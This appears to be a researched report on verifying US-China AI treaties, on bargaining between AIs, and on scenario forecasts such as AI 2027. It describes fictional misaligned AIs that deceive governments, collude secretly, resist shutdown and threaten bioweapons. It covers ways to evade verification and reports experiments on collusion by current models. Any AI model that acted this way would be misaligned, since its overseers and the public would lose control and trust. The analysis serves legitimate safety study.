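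*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by RAND researchers, divides verification into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that each side's declared computing follows the rules, and that neither side has undeclared computing at known or hidden sites. The paper describes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

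| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a record of its work | A supplier could build in a flaw |
| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters show whether power use fits the declared work | The analysis still has unsolved technical problems |
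| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | A small, loyal group might not talk |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Any one of the layers, if fully developed, could in principle verify compliance by itself, but using several would protect against a failure in one. Baker and colleagues think states could introduce the last three fairly soon, but that a determined cheat could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have done much more work on them.

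The main technical option in *AI 2027* is a hardware-enabled mechanism, a device that sits with each chip in a sealed box and checks that the chip's work complies with the treaty. Each side would help design the devices installed on the other's chips, supervise their installation and inspect them for tampering. *AI 2027* also discusses a much simpler rule, under which both sides turn off their chips. Inspectors could verify this more reliably than any other rule, but both countries would lose most of the benefits of AI.

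### How a network tap works

Network taps are one of the more developed options. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes how inspectors might use them. The operator first declares what its chips are doing. A tap then copies the traffic on a cable, often by diverting a little of the light in an optical fibre. It records the time of each message and a fingerprint of its contents, while the operator keeps the contents. Later, the inspectors choose some messages at random and check whether the declared work would have produced them.

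The inspectors need only a small sample. If 1% of the messages come from forbidden work and the inspectors check 500 at random, the chance that they miss all of it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%.

This check would be unusually simple for the chips already running Consensus-1 because both sides would already have the model's weights, whereas inspectors of an ordinary data centre have to verify a secret model without learning its weights. An inspector could send a sampled request to a trusted copy of Consensus-1 and see whether it gave the same answer. The users' data would still need protection.

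Tapping a data centre's network connections would be a small expense for two governments that fear each other's AI. Cankaya estimates that taps on the cables to the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the cost of building the data centre, and that taps on the much faster connections between chips would add roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. For Huawei's $6.4 billion site at Horinger, that would be less than $640,000 for the outside cables and between $13 million and $96 million for the connections between chips.

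The engineering is harder than the funding. Much of the hardware already exists, and stock exchanges use devices that can process traffic at the necessary speed. But optical taps don't work on the copper cables that link many chips within a rack, and manufacturers would need at least a year to start producing an alternative. An operator could also hide information in the exact timing of its traffic, or in parts of a message that the tap doesn't check.

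### Finding the hidden chips

*AI 2040* begins its agreement by locating chips, because inspectors can't use taps to monitor a data centre they don't know exists. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and all are in the United States, China or countries close to one of them. Auditors at the factories would ensure that new chips went only to approved buyers. They would trace older chips through sales records or find them directly, since the largest data centres are the size of small cities. Both countries would then move their chips to "whitesites", data centres that the other side can audit.

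According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips this way. If a country hid the other 1.5% and used them to build the most dangerous AI it could, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That time limit is one reason the plan aims to finish by 2040.

For China, 98.5% looks optimistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news reports of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, but the true total could be 1.3 million higher. That uncertainty about smuggled chips alone is more than forty times 1.5% of China's compute, which would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

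Many of those chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, and their owners might declare them if the deal promised no punishment. Inspectors could search much more thoroughly than outside analysts can. But the inspectors would have to rely on a government that may want to keep some chips hidden, and smuggling has already made sales records unreliable.

A limit stated as a percentage also favours the larger country. If America hid 1.5% of its compute, the hidden amount would be as much as a tenth of China's total, based on the October 2026 shares. The weaker side should therefore ask for the same limit for both countries, stated in H100-equivalents.

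Ordinary computers are less of a worry. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from *AI 2040* that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers linked together. Nobody could organise that in secret. The largest successful training run spread over many locations has reached only 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, even with AI chips. Better algorithms could eventually make smaller collections of computers dangerous, which is another reason the plan has a deadline.

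Consensus-1 could tolerate more hidden compute than *AI 2040*, provided that nobody used the hidden chips to build a much stronger AI. If a country hid a tenth of its chips, it would still be vastly outnumbered. The AI systems running its power grid, banks and offices could also detect signs of the hidden chips, such as unexplained demand for electricity or a group of engineers who had moved to jobs that left no record. Few governments would welcome this monitoring, because the same systems could expose any of their other secrets.

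### What exists in 2026

Treaty-compliant chips do not exist, and nobody can build a superintelligence to run on one. Some AI chips have useful security features, including secure boot and Confidential Computing, which protects data while the chip processes it. These features protect customers and chip owners from hackers, but a treaty would need chips that resist their own owners, who can take them apart in private and may have help from a national intelligence service.

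Verification equipment is now in small trials, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes two. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot system that taps the network of one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the computations to check them. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid's trial is more useful for judging whether verification would work against a determined cheat.

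Demand for these tools is growing. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo is confident that verification is possible, though it builds the equipment.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology in *AI 2040* would take one to two years to prepare, while Harack and colleagues expected in July 2025 that verifying rules for data centres would take a few years of serious effort. The shorter estimate may be right for a working device. A system in hundreds of data centres that two hostile governments both trusted would probably take longer, because each government would want to test the equipment itself and would find faults that the other had to fix.

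Faster AI progress could speed up the engineering, and AIs might do most of it. But then each government would have to decide whether to trust equipment that its rival's AI helped design.

### The cost of waiting for the chips

In *AI 2027* the swap takes several months and causes little disruption. The second scenario has a similar treaty but a much more painful transition. When the treaty is signed in December 2027, AI has sped up research but not yet manufacturing, and the AIs expect making enough treaty-compliant chips to take nearly a year.

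That is plausible as a rough figure. If the world's AI compute doubles every year, chip factories produce as much computing power in a year as already exists. If they could switch to the new design immediately, they could replace half the existing stock in a little over six months and all of it in a year. Human engineers usually take years to design a new chip and start making it, so the scenario depends on AI shortening that stage to a few months.

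The treaty bans AI research from the start of 2028, before better verification equipment is ready, so governments rely on measures that inspectors can check by looking. The governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the chips that stay on.

Cutting the cables works because training needs far more communication than answering questions. When chips in different racks train a model together, they must keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, a full set of updates is about a terabyte. At 10 megabytes per second, sending it would take 28 hours, while sending an answer to a user would take a fraction of a second.

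Before the treaty, only 13% of AI compute served outside users. The 10% of compute that remains could cover about three quarters of that use if all of it went to outside users. But AI companies limit each customer's use and temporarily withdraw their most expensive models. The economy is in disarray, and some people want to abandon the treaty. Governments also carry out intrusive surveillance to find hidden data centres and biological laboratories.

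The shutdown makes hidden chips more valuable. Intelligence agencies hope they have kept hidden compute below 5% of the original total. If the two countries equally split the 10% that stays on, each has 5%, and a country that secretly ran another 5% would have twice as much compute as its rival. Its hidden chips would also still have their fast cables, so it could train new models on them.

*AI 2027* estimates that a country with 5% of its former compute could do research about 5% as fast. If AI had previously sped up research 25-fold, the hidden laboratory would still work 1.25 times as fast as researchers did without AI. That might be tolerable for a few months but would become dangerous if the chips were late.

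The worst of the shutdown ends before the swap is complete. Operators fit large data centres with server verifiers, tamper-resistant devices that let auditors confirm that nobody is training AI there. The operators then reconnect the cables. The first new chips arrive by spring. By the end of 2028 most of the world's AI chips run Consensus-1, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban.

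Most of this loss comes from stopping AI research before the server verifiers exist. If governments developed and installed them in advance, they could enforce the ban while leaving most chips on. A few years of verification research would cost little compared with the loss it could prevent, so it would be worth funding even for a government that doubted it would ever want a joint successor.

### When the designers are misaligned

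The whole plan depends on who designs Consensus-1. In all three endings that include it, the designers are AIs, at least one of them is misaligned, and the treaty the public sees is incomplete or false.

| Ending | What the governments announce | What Consensus-1 also does | Which humans know |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, with Agent-5 | Both sides will replace their AIs with one that wants everyone to flourish | Serves the goals of the two misaligned AIs | None |
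| *AI 2027*, with Safer-4 | A peace treaty | Enforces a secret bargain in which DeepCent-2 gives up China's interests | The White House |
| The second scenario | An AI arms control treaty | Enforces a secret division of outer space among the AIs | The highest levels of the US government |

The ending with Agent-5 is the worst for both nations. The American and Chinese governments celebrate as they replace their chips under international monitoring. Consensus-1 behaves well for months while it builds factories and robots. In 2030 it releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone.

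Verification would not have prevented this. Inspectors could confirm that both sides had installed the same file, that the new chips ran nothing else, and that the old chips were gone. Consensus-1 would be the AI both governments had approved, but neither government understood its goals.

Better verification could make the outcome worse. While two national AIs exist, a government that discovers a fault in one might get help from the other. Once every chip can run only Consensus-1, no other powerful AI is left to oppose it. The features that stop either government from cheating would also prevent them from reversing the decision, even if both wanted to.

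The two AIs would probably catch each other's tricks during the design work, since each wants to protect its own interests. A government might hope for this, but these checks would not protect people whose interests neither AI shares.

If only one of the AIs designing the successor is aligned, only that AI's country is safe. In the ending with Safer-4, the American AI reports the whole bargain to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the peace treaty. In about 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the AI systems that are supposed to help suppress them sabotage the effort. A coup follows, which the AIs on both sides have planned for years. China's inspectors could have checked every chip in America without discovering the full bargain or the planned coup.

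*AI 2040* deals with the problem by delaying the handover of control. It limits AIs to roughly the level of the best human experts until about 2040. They work on alignment in guarded data centres, watched by AIs from other companies and countries. People let AIs control the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, only once they are very confident in the results of that work, while human governments keep control of ordinary policy. Countries may still give their AIs different values, so there need not be a single successor that everyone depends on.

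Governments that wanted a joint successor could similarly use weaker AIs, which people could still check, to design it. The successor would probably be less capable than the AIs it replaced, so a defector that kept its old AI would be harder to defeat. In the earlier model, *k* would be higher, and the two sides would have to convert more of their chips before the treaty could protect them. A safer design would therefore need a longer freeze and stricter inspections.

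## Agreements made by the AIs themselves

In the AI Futures Project's scenarios, governments sign the treaties but their AIs work out the terms. Two AIs with different goals would have a reason to bargain even if neither cared about the other, because a war would destroy chips, factories and power stations that both could use. If they agreed on how the war would probably end, they could divide everything according to that outcome and both do better than by fighting.

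Such a deal could be good or terrible for a country, depending on whom its AI bargains for. If both AIs represent their countries faithfully, the result is a merger much like one the governments might have negotiated themselves. An AI that bargains for itself may trade away its country's interests, which could leave the country subordinate to its rival even with all its data centres still running.

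### Merging two sets of goals

In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compares two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies that can either trade or merge. Trading involves haggling, enforcing contracts and missing some opportunities because each side hides what it knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but leaves the owners with managers who may not act in their interest.

Dai thinks AIs could merge by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then giving it all their information and property. They would have to check its goals only once, while building it, which Dai expects to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If this is right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

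To average their goals, the AIs would have to express them as numbers. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much someone wants it. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that anyone deciding for two parties should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities,

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂,

where the weights add up to 1. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the new AI would take two units of utility from the second party to give one to the first, because 0.7 × 1 is more than 0.3 × 2. The two AIs would therefore bargain over the weights.

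*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two nations that might build a powerful AI together, and proves that giving each nation's interests a fixed weight is wasteful if the two have different beliefs. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but no robot with fixed weights can do as well for both.

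Dai had suggested averaging the AIs' beliefs as well as their goals. A robot that weighted the AIs equally would put the chance of red at 50% and cut the cake in half.

An agreement is efficient if no other would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Critch shows that an efficient joint AI must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and must also shift its weights towards whoever predicts better. Each observation multiplies a party's weight by the probability the party had given it, so the first party's new weight is

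*w*₁*p*₁ / (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂).

Suppose the weights start equal, and the AI observes something that the first party had given a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3. The first party's new weight is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and the second's is 0.25.

Both parties would accept this rule in advance because each expects, based on its own beliefs, that the observation will raise its weight from 0.5 to an average of 0.69. They can't both be right, and the loser's weight can fall quickly. After three observations like this one in a row, the first party would have 96% of the weight.

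Under such an agreement between nations, a country that had predicted badly would find the joint AI serving it less and less, and its leaders might be unable to tell whether the agreed formula or a betrayal was the cause. They might prefer to fix the weight given to each country's interests, even though this gives up some of the possible gains.

Efficiency also doesn't determine the starting weights on each party's interests. As Critch points out, an AI that served one party and ignored the other would still be efficient. Neither party would join unless it expected to do better than it could alone, and each has a reason to exaggerate how well it could do alone.

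### Dividing the prize

Suppose two AIs want the same prize, worth 1, and a war over it would destroy 20% of it. The stronger AI has a 70% chance of winning, so it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting. The weaker AI can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Neither would accept an agreement that gives it less than it can expect from fighting.

The fallbacks add up to 0.80, so a deal would save 0.20 of the prize. A standard way to divide this saving is the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If each AI values every extra bit of the prize as much as the last, each gets half the saving, and they end up with 0.66 and 0.34.

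If each AI instead believes it has a 70% chance of winning, both fallbacks are 0.56. They add up to 1.12, which is more than the whole prize, so no deal can satisfy both. The table compares these cases with two others.

| Chances of winning | Share of the prize lost in a war | Fallbacks | Nash split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 70% and 30% | 20% | 0.56 and 0.24 | 0.66 and 0.34 |
| Each gives itself 70% | 20% | 0.56 and 0.56 | No deal |
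| Each gives itself 70% | 40% | 0.42 and 0.42 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Both say 90% and 10% | 20% | 0.72 and 0.08 | 0.82 and 0.18 |

A more destructive war can make a deal possible even when both sides are overconfident, as the third row shows. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, a deal is possible when the war would destroy more than about 29% of the prize.

A side that dislikes risk gets less of the prize. Suppose the stronger AI in the first row needs four times as much of the prize to be twice as satisfied. For that AI, a 70% chance of winning what the war leaves is only as good as getting 0.39 of the prize for certain, and its share in the Nash split drops from 0.66 to 0.57.

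Very capable AIs might estimate their chances of winning a conflict more accurately than governments do. But Clifton argues in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that two such AIs could still fight and leave both worse off. This could happen if they hide information about their strength, can't make promises the other side can trust, or commit themselves to incompatible demands.

The last row of the table illustrates why promises matter. Suppose the AIs' chances of winning a fight are 70% and 30% today, but both know they will be 90% and 10% next year. The weaker AI expects to get 0.18 from bargaining next year, but 0.24 from fighting today. It should therefore attack now, unless the stronger AI can bind itself to today's terms.

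Clifton adds that some AIs might mind conflict less than others. If developers rewarded an AI for beating its opponents rather than for its own score, it could learn to accept losses to hurt a rival. A race between nations could encourage this kind of training, especially for military AI.

### Three fictional bargains

In the *AI 2027* ending with Agent-5, only DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. Their goals differ, but in 2028 they agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons with DeepCent's models, while the Chinese AIs make the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both governments then let AIs run new weapons programmes and factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. The two AIs gain power from this arms race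 and later propose to end it.

In the ending with Safer-4, DeepCent-2 makes its offer to Safer-4 without Beijing's knowledge. It admits that it is misaligned, but in deniable terms, such as euphemisms in its public writing. It wants to gather power, compute and certain kinds of information forever, and regards the Chinese population as an annoyance. Safer-4 has the stronger position, so it gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state, in return for an extra few percent of space.

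Washington could in theory warn Beijing, though it gains from staying silent. *AI 2027* concludes that advanced lie detectors probably wouldn't help, because China would not trust detectors built by American AIs, and Chinese AIs might sabotage the ones they built themselves.

The AI Futures Project's second scenario has two bargains. The first is between Agent-4 and DeepCent's model, later called Deep-2, after Chinese hackers steal Agent-4. The two AIs mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout DeepCent's operations, so that neither can seize power alone and each continues to need the other.

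In December 2027, Deep-2 and Agent-4 contact Elara-3, the mostly aligned American AI. By then they control weapons in several countries, including biological ones, and they threaten to use these weapons to try to take over the world. They offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of space. In the final split, Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the other 25% for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese leadership, which is much more powerful than any government that runs Agent-4.

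In all three cases, the AIs rely on a joint successor to enforce what they have agreed.

| Bargain | What the AIs get | Who is deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 | A successor that serves both AIs' goals | Both governments and everyone else |
| Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | Safer-4: most of space and a free hand on Earth; DeepCent-2: the rest of space | The Chinese government and the public everywhere |
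| Deep-2, Agent-4 and Elara-3 | 50%, 25% and 25% of space; Elara-3 also has a free hand on Earth | The Chinese government, the governments that run Agent-4, and the public everywhere |

The 50/25/25 split looks strangely generous to Agent-4 and Deep-2, which together get three quarters of space even though in November they put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%. If a war would destroy 20% of the prize, the simple model gives them a combined fallback of 0.08 and a combined Nash share of 0.18. In the scenario, Elara-3 agrees to the split because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are more willing to gamble.

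Another reason is that the two sides want different things. By fighting, the United States could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of everything it values. The deal gives it Earth and a quarter of space. If Earth makes up a fraction *e* of what it values, the deal is worth *e* + 0.25(1 − *e*), which exceeds 0.72 when *e* is above about 63%. A government that cared mainly about Earth should therefore accept. It could probably have got more, though, since Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have gained from any share of space above 8%.

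*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary negotiations. When two agents divide a single resource, one can gain only at the other's expense, but with several resources they can often find a split that suits both. Misaligned AIs may therefore be easier to bargain with if their goals are very unlike ours. This doesn't help China, because DeepCent-2 doesn't value the Chinese people and so is willing to trade them away.

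### Goals that nobody can write down

Harsanyi's formula requires utility functions, and today's models don't have any that engineers can find and copy. Future AIs may not either, in which case saying they could merge their utility functions would mean little more than saying people could.

Defenders of the idea reply that an AI might only need to isolate the part of its network that judges outcomes, rather than write its goals down. Two AIs could then train a successor to score well on a weighted average of both judgements. But the weights would mean little until the AIs had agreed on a common scale. If one network scored outcomes from 0 to 10 and the other from 0 to 1,000, equal weights would favour the second about a hundredfold. Each AI would also have an incentive to exaggerate its scores, so each would have to understand how the other's network produced its scores.

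The AIs could also negotiate a written compromise and train a successor to follow it, as *AI 2027* imagines for its treaty. They would not need utility functions for this, but they would still have to solve the alignment problem.

AIs that could merge might outcompete those that couldn't. That would favour AIs with simple goals, such as gathering compute, because simple goals are easier to isolate, check and combine. An AI that tried to serve everything people care about would be at a disadvantage. The ability to merge would probably develop gradually, though, so people might see AIs making smaller bargains before any could merge completely.

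Dai draws two further conclusions in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. One is that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves, so they would have no reason of their own to preserve human laws. Dai was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property.

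The other conclusion is that a "corrigible" AI, which lets people shut it down or change it, seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't allow this or that answers to different people. Dai sees this as a weakness, since an AI that can't merge may lose to AIs that can. It also protects a government that fears betrayal. If China's AI had to accept correction from Beijing, it could not permanently hand its powers to a successor that Beijing could not correct. The AI would have to be truly corrigible, however, and DeepCent-2 only pretends to be loyal.

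### Promises that bind

An AI may find it easier to break a promise than a person does. Others can find and punish a person who cheats, because a person has one body and usually one identity. But an AI can copy itself to another data centre, and those it cheated may not know which copies took part in the deal.

AIs could also have better ways to make promises. They might let each other inspect copies of themselves, but each would need proof that the copy it received was real and not a harmless imitation. Building a joint successor avoids this problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a simpler example, an AI that commits to erasing any private information it receives.

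The same report warns that AIs able to make credible commitments could also use them for extortion and brinkmanship. An AI that could bind itself to keep a treaty could also bind itself to start a war unless its rival surrendered.

In a research agenda on such conflicts, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If checking the other side's commitment takes time, both might commit before either discovers that the other has. Their demands would then add up to 120%, and neither AI could back down.

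One remedy is for each AI to drop its demand if it finds that the other has made an incompatible one, but a rival that knew this would have a reason to demand more. An AI might therefore decide that an unconditional demand was safer. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) allows for more elaborate rules. For example, an AI might demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. The model doesn't assume that both AIs will correctly predict each other's rules, since each may have to choose its own before it knows the other's.

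The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to make failed negotiations less harmful without changing what each side demands. In one example, two AIs are negotiating over a successor's values. One demands 50% and the other 80%, so they can't agree, and the second AI is committed to triggering a doomsday device. Both could add a clause under which, if bargaining fails, they compete for control without using the device. Their demands would stay the same, but they would avoid the worst outcome. The center's agenda calls such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

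Another version gives an AI a "surrogate goal". Its designers make it respond to a threat of something harmless, such as running a pointless simulation, exactly as it would to a threat against what it really values. A rival can then gain as much from the harmless threat as from the real one, and carrying out the harmless threat does little damage.

Neither method is certain to work. An AI that expected failure to do it little harm might demand more from the start, and its rival might refuse the arrangement for that reason. Developers could also block the arrangement by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI to change its own goals without human approval. That rule is usually sensible, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had cut it off from its overseers.

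Clifton also points out that AIs may become able to start a destructive war before they can design trustworthy successors or inspect each other's workings. Until then, they might be little better than people at making binding deals. An AI could also put off making itself easier to inspect because the work would slow it down and let its rival get ahead.

### Proving strength without losing it

Suppose both AIs in the bargaining model think that the weaker one has a 30% chance of winning. The weaker AI then secretly builds a weapon that raises its chance to 50%. Its fallback is now 0.40, so the old offer of 0.34 is no longer enough. The AIs may fight if it keeps the weapon secret, but if it reveals the weapon, its rival might build a defence that pushes the weaker AI's chance back to 30%.

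A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the 50/25/25 bargain requires Agent-4 and Deep-2 to convince Elara-3 that their weapons are real, even though they have been hiding the production of those weapons. The more they reveal about the weapons, the more easily Elara-3 can find and destroy them. The scenario deals with this only briefly, by having their message confirm what Elara-3 already suspected.

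One solution is to reveal the strength of the weapon but not how it works. The AIs could put copies of themselves in a sealed system, where the copies would examine each other's secrets and report only the chance of winning they agreed on. In the example, they would report 50%, and the AIs would split the prize equally. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, studies a related arrangement in which one side reveals private information only if the other has committed to a particular agreement. For AIs that can make such commitments and disclosures, a deal that avoids wasteful conflict always exists, though the AIs may still fail to settle on it.

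The sealed system would be hard to build. If the rival controls the computer on which the copies meet, it may be able to read everything. If neither controls it, both have to trust its hardware and believe that the copies are real. A weapon that worked by breaking into computers would be especially hard to assess, since it might also break into the sealed system. Even saying that it has a secret weapon gives an AI's rival a reason to look for one. In some cases, an AI might decide that fighting was less risky than letting anyone check its strength.

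Some private information may also be too complicated to prove. A rival could count an AI's chips and missiles, but might have to run computationally intensive simulations of the AI's behavior to learn how willing it was to fight.

### Experiments with current models

Current models can't build a joint successor that combines their goals, or bind their successors to a deal. Researchers have tested simpler abilities, such as cooperating in secret and keeping agreements.

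*Colosseum* (2026) studied agents that were supposed to cooperate as a group. The researchers opened a secret channel between two of them, gave them ordinary instructions, and compared the results with runs in which all the agents used one public channel. The pair gained an advantage with 57.89% of the models, and with 78.95% when the researchers prompted the agents to collude. AI judges saw a clear increase in collusion in only 10.53% of the models without that prompting and in 78.95% with it.

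These percentages match 11, 15 and 2 models out of 19. The results without prompting are weak evidence of hidden collusion, though *Colosseum* interprets them as a sign of it. Any advantage above zero counted, and chance would have put about half the models above zero even if the secret channel had made no difference. The results with prompting are more convincing and show that most of the models would collude when asked to.

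*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered competing agents two secret tools for colluding. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each accepted in 15 trials with each tool. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted one tool in 15 trials and the other in nine.

The highest collusion rates come from a test that used longer interactions. *PROVE* (2026) reports that ten released models colluded in between 14% and 85% of episodes, with Google's Gemma 4 31B colluding least. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at the assigned task but colluded in 82% of episodes, so choosing a more capable model does not protect against collusion.

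Training on fewer than 200 interactions reduced collusion by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B to 1% of episodes without making it worse at its task. The researchers tested it in the environment where they had trained it, so the improvement might not carry over to new situations. An AI might also learn to detect when researchers are watching and collude only when they aren't.

These figures describe individual models, so they are a poor guide to how readily an American model would collude with a Chinese one. Two copies of one model may find it easier to cooperate because they share whatever goals they have. Models from rival developers would have to overcome differences in training, although distillation has probably made some of them more alike. The tests also measure cooperation within a single task. To make a deal like DeepCent-2's, an AI would need a goal that lasted for months, a way to contact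 its rival unnoticed, and some means of enforcing the deal.

AI agents that reach an agreement may still fail to keep it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes "agreement abandonment", in which a negotiating agent publicly commits to something, such as taking half of the available silicon, and then does something else without warning. The agent might be cheating, or it might have lost track of what it promised. A contract with penalties would deter only deliberate cheating.

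*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tests self-interested agents that write their own contracts. According to the paper, an outside authority can enforce a contract correctly only if it knows what the agents agreed to. Two governments overseeing negotiations between their AIs would also have difficulty knowing what the AIs had agreed to.

Current models also seem unprepared for the harder kinds of bargaining. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have the informal impression that models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. The researchers plan to test whether models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements later.

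A government could use training like *PROVE*'s to make its own AI less likely to collude, but it could not control what the rival's AI would accept.

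## How scenario forecasts judge US-China consolidation

Most of the grand bargains described so far come from three scenarios that the AI Futures Project wrote for different purposes. *AI 2027* is a forecast. The second scenario, about rival American companies, explores what would follow if two of that forecast's assumptions changed. *AI 2040* is a recommendation. All three put American and Chinese AI under some form of shared direction, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent scenarios would be, because Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland worked on all of them.

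### How the authors worked

The *AI 2027* team wrote its scenario one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next until it reached an ending. It then discarded the draft and started over, many times. According to *The AI 2027 Report* (2025), a repost of the scenario's front page, the team drew on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and its members' earlier forecasts.

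In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. They chose what they thought most likely on the biggest questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved, then filled in many details they knew were individually unlikely. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% probability to the particular goals the misaligned AIs end up with. The bargains between AIs depend on those goals, so they are at least as uncertain.

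Choosing the most likely event for every month would have made a worse forecast, because it would have left out drastic events that are unlikely in any one month but can be likely over several years. For example, an event with a 3% chance of happening each month has a 67% chance (1 − 0.97³⁶) of happening at least once in three years. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more such events. A treaty between rival superpowers could be one, since it might be improbable in any given month but fairly likely over a decade.

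The team also published numerical forecasts, but these only partly shaped the story. The team made the compute forecast early and copied its numbers into the scenario. It forecast when AI would automate research, and how fast progress would then be, later, when changing the story's dates would have taken a great deal of work. Those later forecasts helped space out the milestones but otherwise mostly explain the team's reasoning.

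Lifland and his coauthors wrote the racing ending of AI 2027 first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point. They tried for a while to write a version that would still end well if solving alignment took longer than two or three months. Lifland says they couldn't make it realistic because the geopolitical assumptions were very hard to justify. This failed attempt may be the most informative part of the project on the question of merger, because the forecasters wanted the two governments to give each other more time and couldn't find a believable way for them to do it.

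*AI 2040* depicts the long slowdown that the earlier team could not write, but it does so by assuming good choices in Washington. According to Astral Codex Ten, America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably and may try to thwart it. Kokotajlo calls the method "scenario scrutiny". Many plans for AI sound reasonable until someone writes out, year by year, how they would work, so he thinks anyone with a plan should do this. A plan that passes this test is more likely to work if a government adopts it, but passing is much weaker evidence that any government will adopt it.

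The second scenario changes *AI 2027* by giving OpenBrain two close American competitors and having Agent-4 resist being shut down. The scenario's author wrote it during a research training programme, and Lifland and Kokotajlo helped to choose the events. He considers these events the most likely given the two changes, and Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that they are at least plausible. The exception is the treaty, which he thinks could just as easily collapse and lead to a world war. He had it hold largely because that was easier to model.

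The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, deliberately avoided choosing one most likely future. Its *Advanced AI possible futures* belongs to a set of five scenarios, which CFG built by listing the main uncertainties and combining different answers to them. CFG convened independent experts to comment on the drafts and contacted existing scenario projects such as *AI 2027*. The possibilities in CFG's summary include a plateau in AI's abilities, competition between countries, and a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI. The summary also includes a consolidation of power, but among companies.

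In one of the centre's five scenarios, AI spreads slowly through the economy without transforming it as promised, and private funding for huge training facilities dries up. In that world, the two governments would have little reason to merge their AI programmes or to fear each other's. But the centre did not try to judge which scenario is most likely, so this can't count as a forecast against a merger. The scenarios do show that the case for a merger depends heavily on how capable AI becomes.

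### The storylines

The two endings of *AI 2027* begin the same way. By early 2027 AIs are close to doing all of OpenBrain's coding. China steals the company's model, which leaves DeepCent only a few months behind. AIs then take over the research itself and reach superintelligence in about a year. OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI is sabotaging safety work, and someone resigns and leaks the evidence to the New York Times. A committee of officials and company leaders then votes on whether to keep racing.

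If the committee votes to race, the misaligned AIs build successors that share their goals. They gain robots and factories from the 2028 arms race, and in 2029 they offer both governments a treaty that would create a joint successor. AXRP's guest calls this a phantom deal because the AIs supposed to represent the two countries are both misaligned.

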